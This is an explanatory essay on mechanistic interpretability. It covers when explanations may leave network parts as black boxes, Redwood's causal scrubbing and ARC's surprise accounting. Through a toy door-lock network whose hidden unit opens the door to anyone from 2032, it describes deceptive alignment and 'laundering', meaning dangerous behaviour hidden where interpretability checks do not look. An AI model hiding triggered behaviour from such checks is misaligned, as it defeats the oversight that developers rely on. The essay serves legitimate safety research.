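# Explaining a neural network while treating parts of it as black boxes

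## What an explanation of a network can leave out

A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers design the training process but do not choose the individual weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

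Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the mechanisms by which a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers usually produce an explanation, which consists of a simpler description of the steps from input to output and a claim about which parts of the network carry out which steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's opaque low-level detail. A simplification has to leave something out. Researchers set some parts aside because they think those parts do not matter, and they include others as black boxes, using their inputs and outputs without explaining what happens in between. Researchers do not agree on when this is acceptable, and the question becomes pressing when somebody wants to cite an explanation as evidence that a network will not do something dangerous.

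### A network small enough to read

In an invented example, a network controls the lock on an office door. Each request to open the door supplies three inputs: the visitor's badge number, from 0 to 9; a value p, which is 1 if the visitor typed the right PIN and 0 if not; and the year. The network has three internal units and an output.

- Unit A holds one weight for each badge and outputs the weight for the badge at hand: a = 1 for nine of the badges, and a = 0 for badge 7.
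- Unit B computes b = max(0, a + p − 1), which comes to 1 when a and p are both 1, and to 0 otherwise.
- Unit C computes c = max(0, year − 2031).
- The output is b + c, and the door opens if that sum is greater than one half.

A researcher can draw this as a computational graph, with a node for each computation and an arrow from each node to the nodes that use its result. The badge feeds A; A and the PIN feed B; the year feeds C; and B and C feed the output. The graph of a large network has the same form but far more nodes. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the nodes are typically neurons and attention heads. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another.

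A unit's activation is the value it takes on a particular input. For badge 3 with the right PIN in 2026, the activations are a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the door opens. For badge 7 with the right PIN, a and b are both 0 and the door stays shut. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Suppose the examples come from the door's log for 2020 to 2026, every badge appears equally often, and visitors type the right PIN half the time whatever their badge. The right answer is to open the door only when the PIN is right and the badge is not 7. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, this network's loss is zero.

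A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. "This badge is valid" is a feature in the door network, and A's activation represents it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers also use the word for the internal thing that does the representing. Real networks seldom have one unit per feature. Single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature, so many researchers look for features in directions, which are combinations of activation across many neurons. A circuit is a small subnetwork that performs most of the computation for some task, which is roughly how *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses the term. For the logged requests, A and B and their arrows make up a circuit.

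An ablation is an experiment that disables a part to see what changes. The common versions replace the part's activation with zero, with its average over the data, or with its activation on another input drawn at random from the data (resampling ablation). The results can differ a good deal. Setting a to 0 treats every visitor as the holder of badge 7, so the door never opens and the loss rises from 0 to 45 per cent. Setting a to its average of 0.9, a value that A never produces, opens the door to anyone with the right PIN, and the loss is only 5 per cent. Resampling gives a loss of 9 per cent. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues for resampling because the claim under test is usually that a part carries no relevant information, and a resampled activation removes the information while keeping the part's normal range of values. Ablating unit C leaves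 the loss at zero in all three versions.

### Four kinds of omission

The simplest way to leave out a part is to call it unimportant. A researcher might explain the door by describing A and B and adding that C doesn't affect the result, which is true for every request in the log. Redwood Research did much the same with a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. They grouped everything else that reaches the output into a single node, "other terms", which they claimed was unimportant.

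A researcher can also state what a part computes without stating how. "B outputs 1 exactly when the badge is valid and the PIN is right" leaves out the addition, the subtraction and the cut-off at zero. The description can still be tested, because anyone who has it can predict B's output for badge 4 with a wrong PIN, without access to the network, and then compare the prediction with B's actual output.

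An oracle query is a step in an explanation at which someone runs the network, or a piece of it, to get a value instead of deriving that value. The term comes from computer science, where an oracle is a device that returns answers without showing any working. An oracle query commits the researcher to much less than a derivation would. For example, "Feed the badge number to A, take whatever comes out, and open the door if it is 1 and the PIN is right" contains an oracle query to A. This recipe gives the right answer for every logged request, but it would match the network just as well if A output 0 for badge 3 instead of badge 7, so no discovery about which badges A accepts could count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a whole network is treated as an oracle, the only reasons left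 for believing its predictions are external ones, such as a good track record.

An explanation can also leave out why the data has the patterns it does. A holds a zero for badge 7 because the right answer in the log was always to refuse it. The owner may have lost the badge or left the company, but nobody could tell which from the weights. The standard example comes from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The model contains this association, but its causes lie in American political history, so an explanation of the model has to take the association as given. Such a fact is called an empirical regularity.

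These categories overlap at the edges. On the logged requests, "C is unimportant" and "C always outputs 0" amount to the same thing, though the second is at least a claim someone could check for other years.

### Two perfectly accurate explanations

A researcher could offer an explanation with a single node that contains the whole network. This explanation agrees with the network on every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, because it consists of running the network. The researcher could also offer a table that lists every input beside its output. For the logged years, the table has 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 rows, and every row is correct.

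Neither explains how the network works. A different network could store the 140 answers one by one, with no unit for valid badges, and the same table would fit it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real case, a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a table of correct sums would not have revealed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. The table of 140 answers is behaviourally faithful in every row but has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

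It is hard for a simple rule to exclude both explanations, because what excludes one tends to allow the other. A limit on length excludes the table, because for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, covering prompts of just ten fragments would take about 10^47 rows. But the single node is as short as an explanation can be, so a rule that rewards brevity will favour it unless the weights inside the node count towards the length. A ban on running the network excludes the single node but still allows the table.

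Forbidding omissions altogether does not help either. For any input, a researcher can write down every operation that the network performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, accepts this record as a valid mechanistic explanation but not a good one, partly because it treats every input separately and so unifies nothing. A good explanation therefore has to leave something out, and the difficulty is in saying what it may omit and under what conditions.

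### Gaps in other sciences

Philosophers of science have faced this problem in biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. On this account, a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between start and finish, but it does not have to keep breaking components into smaller ones indefinitely. Each field stops at components it regards as unproblematic. Molecular biologists in 1999, for example, typically stopped at molecules and chemical bonds and did not go on to quantum mechanics. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and stress that the stopping point differs between fields and can change.

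A mechanism sketch is a description of a mechanism with pieces missing. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the source of energy and the site of assembly, but no step that could put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson's diagram of the following year included such a step, in which amino acids fitted into shaped holes in RNA, but it turned out to be wrong. Biologists later worked out that the ordering depends on hydrogen bonds between messenger RNA and transfer RNA.

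Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that unmarked gaps in an explanation are worse than marked ones. A description may use a word such as "encode", "process" or "represent" where it should specify an activity. Craver calls these words filler terms. They are harmless as acknowledged placeholders, but people who forget that a term is provisional have "only an illusion of understanding". Interpretability research uses the same vocabulary, and "this head encodes the subject of the sentence" may be a finding or a filler, depending on whether anyone can specify the encoding. The least explanatory models on Craver's scale reproduce only a system's inputs and outputs, and he describes them as complete black boxes. Accurate predictions do not make such a model an explanation. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse predicted the electrical behaviour of many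 kinds of neuron, but they insisted that they had not explained it.

Williams and colleagues think that much of this carries over to networks. In their view, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, no level of description is privileged, and the level worth describing depends on the researcher's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and observe that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require far more precision than rough steering does. Yet they define mechanistic explanations as ones with no unexplained gaps. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, doubts that the philosophers' conditions are strict enough even in biology, since for any phenomenon an enormous range of models meets them and only a handful seem to explain it.

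The analogy also has a weakness. A biologist who stops at the hydrogen bond can rely on what chemists have learned by studying hydrogen bonds for their own sake, but nobody has studied unit C that way. When an explanation of a network stops at a part that training produced, usually no related science has established how that part behaves.

### Laundering

Unit C outputs 0 for every request in the log. In 2032 it will output 1, the sum will exceed one half, and the door will open for any badge and any PIN. An explanation that describes A and B and dismisses C matches the network on all 140 logged combinations, and ablating C with logged requests never changes an answer. But that explanation would mislead someone who wants to know whether the door is secure.

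*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a similar example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal. The model in the example behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Laundering means placing behaviour that matters in a part that an explanation does not describe, test or penalise. Dismissing a part is only one way to do this. Another is to describe the output over the whole log, truthfully, as "The door opens for a valid badge and a right PIN". An oracle query to the full network would return the correct answer in 2032, but a researcher who never asks about 2032 learns nothing from it. Someone might even take it as a brute fact about the data that the door has never opened to a stranger. This last version troubles Matolcsi. He argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that if researchers may write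 off a model's good behaviour in tests as one more regularity in the data, they have made no progress on alignment, and he could not see where to draw the line between that regularity and "Obama" following "Barack".

Laundering can happen in good faith, as when a researcher who has only the log drops C. Optimisation can also cause it. Redwood Research and others hope to have programs search for explanations that score well, and such a search will put the awkward parts of a network wherever they give the best score. None of this is evidence that real networks contain anything like C, but if they did, the explanation in terms of A and B would be exactly the same.

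Researchers have taken five main positions on when a black box is acceptable. Under Redwood's causal scrubbing, a part may remain a black box if swapping its activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent does not change the network's behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) allows black boxes but adds a penalty, measured in bits, for how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. By 2026, in a reply to Matolcsi, ARC had moved to the position that researchers should explain everything a network computes and take only facts about the data as given. A fourth group of researchers states explanations in terms of learned features, which tools such as sparse autoencoders extract from the activations, and accepts an error term for whatever the features miss. The strictest view, which developed from work on compact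 proofs by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, is that a nonlinear part may remain a black box only if there is a proved bound on what it can do.

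## Causal scrubbing: allowing a black box when swapping activations changes nothing

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022. Until then, researchers had tested each explanation with whatever experiment seemed to suit it, which made the results hard to compare. Redwood wanted one procedure that could give any precisely stated explanation a numerical score. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if the activation of unit A in the door network depends only on whether a badge is valid, its activation for badge 3 should work just as well when the visitor holds badge 5. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that an explanation permits and measures how much worse the network performs.

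### The hypothesis and the algorithm

To use the method, a researcher has to write the explanation as a hypothesis with three components:

- G is a graph of the network's own computation. It includes the calculation of the loss, so its output is the quantity that the researcher wants to explain.
- I is the interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose nodes usually compute features that a person can name.
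- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I with a node of G. Two nodes of I can't share a node of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one too.

The researcher claims that each matched node of G represents the value of its partner in I, and that the unmatched nodes don't matter for the behaviour. The correspondence contains no rule for turning a value in I into an activation in G. The behaviour is always an average over a dataset, most often the average loss.

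Redwood illustrates causal scrubbing with a network that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, D combines their activations, and the output is the loss of D's answer against the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second number is, and D represents whether at least one of those two numbers is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number play no part.

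Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7) and the label is "true". The algorithm works backwards from the output, drawing other inputs from the dataset as it goes. With some made-up draws, a run looks like this:

1. D's partner in I is true for (5, 6, 7). The algorithm therefore picks at random another input for which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4), and lets D work from that one. The label stays "true".
2. For (8, 0, 4), A's partner is true and B's partner is false. The algorithm picks an input for A whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 9), and an input for B whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5). C can have any input at all, such as (1, 9, 2).
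3. Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number. The algorithm keeps the 6 and takes the other two numbers from a random input, (2, 8, 3), so A runs on (6, 8, 3). In the same way, B keeps its 2 and runs on (4, 2, 1).
4. D combines the activations that A, B and C produced on these three unrelated inputs, and the algorithm scores D's answer against the label.

The original input contributes only its label and the fact that D's output should be "true". If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true". The algorithm repeats the procedure for many inputs and averages the loss. An average well above the network's normal loss means that the swaps destroyed information the network was using but the hypothesis left out.

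In step 3, A's second and third numbers came from the same random input. Redwood made this the rule for all the unimportant inputs to a given node, because otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher had drawn the graph, for instance on whether an attention layer appears as one node or eight. Redwood also proved that the algorithm produces the most random mixture of inputs (the one with maximum entropy) that still gives every node of I the combinations of values it would normally receive. The procedure can be slow because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

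One of the method's authors later regretted calling it a test of hypotheses. In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a study of the method on small artificial graphs, this author preferred to say that the algorithm derives a strong prediction from the hypothesis, which a researcher can then compare with the truth. A mismatch counts against the hypothesis, but a match does not rule out other hypotheses.

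### What stays closed

In the run above, the algorithm used the network's own A, B, C and D. The researcher did not have to specify what number A produces for (6, 8, 3), so every node is an oracle query. The interpretation graph is used only to sort inputs into groups, such as by whether the first number is greater than 3. A researcher who mistakenly thought that A signals "3 or less" would sort the inputs into the same groups and, after adjusting the rule for D to match, get the same score. Redwood acknowledges that checking the groups is weaker than checking that an activation represents a feature. It considers the weaker check enough for a meaningful test, but not enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

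*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example with a graph that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and computes whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. The hypothesis had a single node, "x₀ is greater than x₁", and did not include the reciprocals. The two conditions always agree for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss was still zero after 10,000 resamplings. The limitation applies only to what happens within a node. The same commenter pointed out that if a hypothesis says a network sorts lists by quicksort and gives the steps of quicksort separate nodes, it will fail the test if the network really uses mergesort.

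But nodes can be very large. Redwood Research's first hypothesis about the transformer that classifies strings of brackets reduced the whole network to five computations. One of these is head 2.0, an attention head in the last of the three layers (numbered from 0). Its node includes everything in layers 0 and 1 that contributes to the head's output. Redwood hypothesized that head 2.0 checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, but did not yet specify how the network counts the brackets.

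A researcher can even put the whole network in one node and claim that its output represents whether the string is balanced. The algorithm may then replace the output for one balanced string with the output for another, which doesn't change the average loss. Simply running the network therefore counts as a perfect explanation.

### Rewriting the network to create a remainder

Redwood allows G to be any graph that gives the same output as the original network on every input in the dataset, even if it doesn't follow the network's architecture. A researcher may therefore copy a node, merge several nodes or split one into a sum. Most of these rewrites only reorganize the computation, but splitting a node can create a remainder.

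Suppose a researcher has a formula, φ, that predicts the activation of some part of the network. The researcher can rewrite the activation as

activation = φ(input) + (activation − φ(input)),

which is true whatever φ is. The term in brackets is the residual, or the error of the prediction. The researcher then claims that only φ matters, and the algorithm takes the residual from another input. If φ predicts 0.80 and the part outputs 0.83, the residual is 0.03. If the other input has a residual of −0.05, the scrubbed network carries on with 0.75. When φ is a poor formula, the residual contains information that the network needs, and swapping it raises the loss.

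Redwood applied this rewrite to head 0.0 of the bracket checker. At an opening bracket, the head roughly averages over the brackets from there to the end of the string. Opening brackets contribute a vector h₁, and closing brackets a nearly opposite vector h₂. If a proportion p of these brackets are opening, the output should be close to φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h₁ − h₂)/2. Swapping the residuals between strings made almost no difference to the score. This hypothesis is more specific than most, because the researchers computed the important part of the activation from p instead of looking it up.

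A related rewrite deals with neurons that respond to several features at once. In the simplest case that Redwood Research analysed, one neuron has to represent two independent quantities, x₁ and x₂, which both average zero. If the neuron squares a weighted sum of the two, its output is

(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂.

Suppose the task requires only the two squares. The last term is then interference, an error that arises because the two quantities share a neuron. Redwood matches the clean terms with features in the interpretation graph and explicitly leaves the error term unexplained. The algorithm then draws the error term from other inputs. Each example now gets an error from another input, but the errors are about as large on average as before, so the loss hardly changes.

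Redwood required the error to be unstructured. Another part of the network might compensate for the interference, for example by subtracting a quantity that rises and falls with x₁x₂. If the researcher swapped in an error term from a different input, the correction would no longer match it, and the loss would go up. The researcher would then have to describe the compensation in the hypothesis.

Redwood conceded that this might look vacuous, since the researchers have rewritten the network as if every feature had its own neuron and then added a term to make up the difference. It replied that the hypothesis is correct because the network does store both quantities in one neuron and tolerates the resulting noise. If the network had been using an unnoticed relationship between the features, the hypothesis would not have reproduced the loss. This is a good reply for the average loss on the dataset,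 but it gives no assurance about other inputs. A hypothesis that put the door network's unit C in the error term would still get a perfect score on the log.

Redwood worried more about the freedom to rewrite networks. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues called it one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. If two researchers rewrite a network into graphs of different shapes, there may be no way to merge their hypotheses into one. The rule also permits uninformative rewrites, such as replacing the network with a lookup table of its outputs. Redwood answered that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not to rule out interpretations that describe no mechanism. Another problem is size. An explanation in terms of separate features has to be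 as large as the network would be if no neuron served more than one feature, and Redwood could not see how to avoid this.

### What the tests found

Redwood reported its results as the percentage of loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss).

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the correct labels are randomly reassigned. A score of 100 per cent means scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0 per cent means the scrubbed network's loss equals the shuffled loss. Scores can be above 100 or below 0 per cent, and Redwood warned against reading the percentage as a fraction of anything.

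Redwood Research tested three claims about the bracket checker. Claim 1 is that three heads supply the output, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 checking the count and the opening bracket, and head 2.1 checking that the nesting depth never goes negative. Claim 2 is that the count check relies on the proportion computed by head 0.0 and the identity of the first bracket. Claim 3 is that head 2.1 gathers its evidence separately from each position in the string. Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88 per cent of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. Redwood concluded that the hypotheses were reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

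Even 72 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale starts from a very high loss. The network's normal loss is 0.0003 and its shuffled loss is 4.30, so recovering 72 per cent leaves a loss of about 1.2. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, and always giving a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would produce a loss of only about 0.57. The scrubbed network does worse partly because it remains extremely confident when it is wrong. This loss may therefore exaggerate how much information the swaps destroyed, but it is hard to call an explanation complete when the scrubbed network has a higher loss than a constant guess.

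The other experiment concerned induction, a simple way for a language model to use repetition. If a text contains "Dursley" and later breaks off at "Durs", the model can use what followed the first "Durs" to predict "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines two attention heads that do this in a small two-layer language model. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to select which positions to copy values from. In the usual account of induction, the queries and values come straight from the words at their own positions, while the keys come from a head in the first layer that records the previous word.

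Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovered. Tested separately, the claim about values scored 90 per cent, the claim about keys 79 and the claim about queries 51. Tested together, the three claims scored 35 per cent.

Redwood then let more information through. Allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the combined score to 62 per cent, and letting the queries and keys depend on the last three words raised it to 76. Some first-layer heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current word. When Redwood left three of these heads and the previous-word head unscrubbed in the queries and keys, the score reached 91 per cent. The researchers were happy with this score but disliked how much less specific the hypothesis had become. In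 the final version, they used the residual rewrite for the queries, splitting the output of the three heads into what it would be if they attended only to the current word, plus an error. They returned to the earlier treatment for the keys. This hypothesis scored 86 per cent.

### Why detailed hypotheses score lower

The more detailed the hypothesis, the more activations the algorithm swaps. Under claim 1 alone, head 2.1 of the bracket checker can read a single coherent string, but under claim 3 it reads every position from a different string. Under the full hypothesis, one run of the network combines activations from as many as 51 inputs. Head 2.1 checks whether the brackets go wrong at any position, so if the researchers have slightly misdescribed the evidence at each position, a trace of an unbalanced string at just one of 42 positions can change the answer. Errors from different parts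 of a hypothesis also accumulate. In the bracket experiments, shortfalls of 12 and 16 points added up to the final 28. Extra swaps occasionally raise a score, when errors that used to coincide start to average out, but they usually lower it.

A score means little without a description of what was inside the nodes. Redwood judged a score of 91% for the induction heads to be worse than one of 86%, because the researchers had obtained the higher score by exempting whole heads from the test. The induction hypotheses also included no claims about features. They specified which paths through the network matter, and their interpretation graph was the network's own graph with some arrows missing.

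Redwood preferred specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not define specificity or build it into the score. It suggested only one way to reward detail, which was to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, and it said it had not thought about this much. Without such a reward, anyone can improve the score by merging nodes until the swaps no longer lower it. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it", and merging nodes makes more implementations compatible with the interpretation.

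### Shlegeris's review and later use

A few months after the work, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author at Redwood Research, wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 per cent. The actual scores were so low that he could not tell whether the explanations had missed some minor factors or were too incomplete to be of any use for alignment. He proposed searching for explanations that score well, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

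In a later review, Shlegeris still thought the measure was by far the most reasonable one available. He now considered the work's main contribution to be its negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, or was likely to, and he wished Redwood had never tried. He said few people had taken up the method because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look as bad as he thought they were, and interpretability researchers don't put much effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful.

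One reply to the review agreed about the scores but described more uses of the test than Shlegeris had. Its writer had tried their own version on explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. All of these networks were tiny, so the reply is compatible with Shlegeris's pessimism about larger ones. Thomas Kwa asked whether that pessimism extended to circuits without labels, where researchers identify the parts that do a task but don't say what each part represents. Another commenter thought that Shlegeris had meant only explanations that people can fully understand. If so, his verdict doesn't rule out explanations made of black boxes, though they would still need to be useful for something.

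The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and the interchange intervention as two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. Geiger and colleagues bring both under one general theory. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets out the causal scrubbing procedure for networks that estimate causal effects. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

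Some recent experiments use only part of causal scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) studies networks that decode speech from brain activity, whether the person speaks aloud, mimes or only imagines speaking. The experimenters copied a small region of activations from one mode into another and took all other activations from a random example. This tests whether the region is sufficient, but does not use an interpretation graph or recursion.

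*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows more clearly how demanding the full standard is. The researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero, to make the circuits easier to read, and drew heavily on causal scrubbing to design their checks. Their circuits were still not fully faithful by Redwood's standard. Swapping activations that should have been equivalent worked for some tasks and not for others. In early results, even resampling the parts outside the circuit was a much harder test than mean ablation, so they used mean ablation and argued that the loss in faithfulness was "not so bad".

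## Surprise accounting: allowing a black box when its cost is counted

Causal scrubbing doesn't penalize treating a node as a black box, so a researcher can usually improve a score by making the nodes bigger. In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, which lets a researcher leave anything unexplained, provided that every coincidence left behind is added to a total, measured in bits. A black box adds nothing to the total if it behaves as anyone would have guessed, but a lot if it happens to do exactly what the network needs. The method therefore needs a standard for what anyone would have guessed, and ARC based one on how mathematicians reason about prime numbers.

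### Assuming no structure until somebody finds some

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard. But someone who knows of no connection between the two events can multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The presumption of independence means estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, until someone gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

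One such reason is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Without corrections, the same calculation predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues call these estimates defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn them.

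A heuristic explanation applies the same reasoning to a network. It estimates the network's behaviour from whatever structure people have pointed out and assumes there isn't any more. ARC prefers this to proof because a proof has to deal with every way parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour being explained. In one image-recognition network, for example, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, a researcher would have to show that no other neuron reacts to the same curves and cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds it, and ARC thinks they are right to.

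These incidental interactions add up. Suppose 100 neurons each add a stray amount between −0.01 and 0.01 to some activation. If a proof can't rule out that all these amounts have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1. If the amounts are unrelated and average zero, the total will typically be about 0.06. ARC tried a heuristic explanation on a small transformer that other researchers had analysed with proofs, and the heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

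However, the estimate is only as good as the search for structure. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy it, but none do. Mathematicians discovered a formula that relates large solutions to smaller ones, and taking it into account lowers the probability to 0. Christiano and colleagues warn that the probabilities in a heuristic argument don't include the risk of such a revision. Estimates of how often a network misbehaves carry the same risk.

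### The Boolean circuit

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin landing heads is worth 1 bit, and ten heads in a row are worth 10. ARC defines

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Their advantage over length and tightness is that both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

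ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which take the same eight inputs. Each half has seven gates that combine values in pairs, in layers of four, two and one, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

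Without an explanation, each of those outputs could just as easily have been FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

A researcher might first notice that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so a run of 256 TRUEs is less remarkable. ARC charges 1 bit for the observation, because the gate could have been an AND:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

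The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs if the two wires into the final gate count as a pair. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each of the eight pairs has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Corresponding values therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. At each layer, corresponding gates of different types preserve the opposition, while gates of the same type destroy it on average. The researcher hasn't yet noticed which gates are which, so the expected correlation halves each time, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. That raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The 15 pairs cost 15 bits, on top of the 1 bit for the OR gate:

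16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The last observation is that each AND gate in the top half matches an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Specifying this for all seven pairs adds another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, which say how to negate ANDs and ORs, the bottom half must now be the exact negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the circuit must output TRUE, and the total falls to 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

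### The price of an oracle query

ARC does not consider what happens if part of the circuit stays closed, but its method can be extended to that case. Suppose a researcher opens the top half, runs the closed bottom half on all 256 inputs, and records that its output is always the opposite of the top half's. Given this record and the final OR gate, the circuit has to output TRUE, so the second term is zero. But the researcher has no structural reason why the halves should disagree. Each output of the bottom half had an even chance of matching the top half's, so the record contains 256 one-bit coincidences:

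1 + 256 + 0 = 257 bits.

The queries have moved the surprise from the behaviour to the explanation without reducing it. Looking inside the bottom half replaces those 256 bits with 22, 15 for the NOT gates and 7 for the ANDs and ORs.

The researcher could record less. An OR gate needs only one TRUE input to output TRUE, so the bottom half's output matters only when the top half's is FALSE. If that happens for about half of the inputs, the record takes about 128 bits, still almost six times as many as opening the box takes.

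Querying a few inputs and generalising doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues want estimators to use a computed value only as one term in the sum being estimated, not as evidence about terms that nobody has computed. ARC later illustrated this with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, a pollster would check 1,000 of them and divide the sum by 1,000. ARC's estimator divides the sum by 2³⁰, because unchecked numbers still count as zero. If all 1,000 values were +1, the pollster's estimate would be 1 and ARC's would be about one in a million.

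In the circuit, 20 queries that all come out opposite add 20 bits to the explanation and leave the other 236 inputs as surprising as before. The total is 1 + 20 + 236 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 119 bits, which is worse than making no queries. After 20 opposite outputs in a row, it would be sensible to bet on another, but that bet assumes the pattern has a cause, which the explanation is supposed to find.

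A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random. If a behaviour requires only random-looking output, a researcher can treat the function as a black box without adding any bits to the total surprise.

Unit C of the door network will open the door to everyone from 2032, but it outputs 0 in all seven logged years. If an unexamined unit is as likely to be on as off in any year, leaving C as a black box adds 7 bits of surprise for those zeros. If the researcher reads C's weights instead, the explanation has to specify when C switches on. That year could fall in any of eight places relative to the logged years, so specifying that it comes after all of them adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The explanation that reveals that C can switch on therefore has the lower total surprise, whereas causal scrubbing gives a perfect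 score to an explanation that dismisses C. The difference is only 4 bits, though, and it depends on treating the seven years as separate coin flips.

### Lookup tables and when to stop

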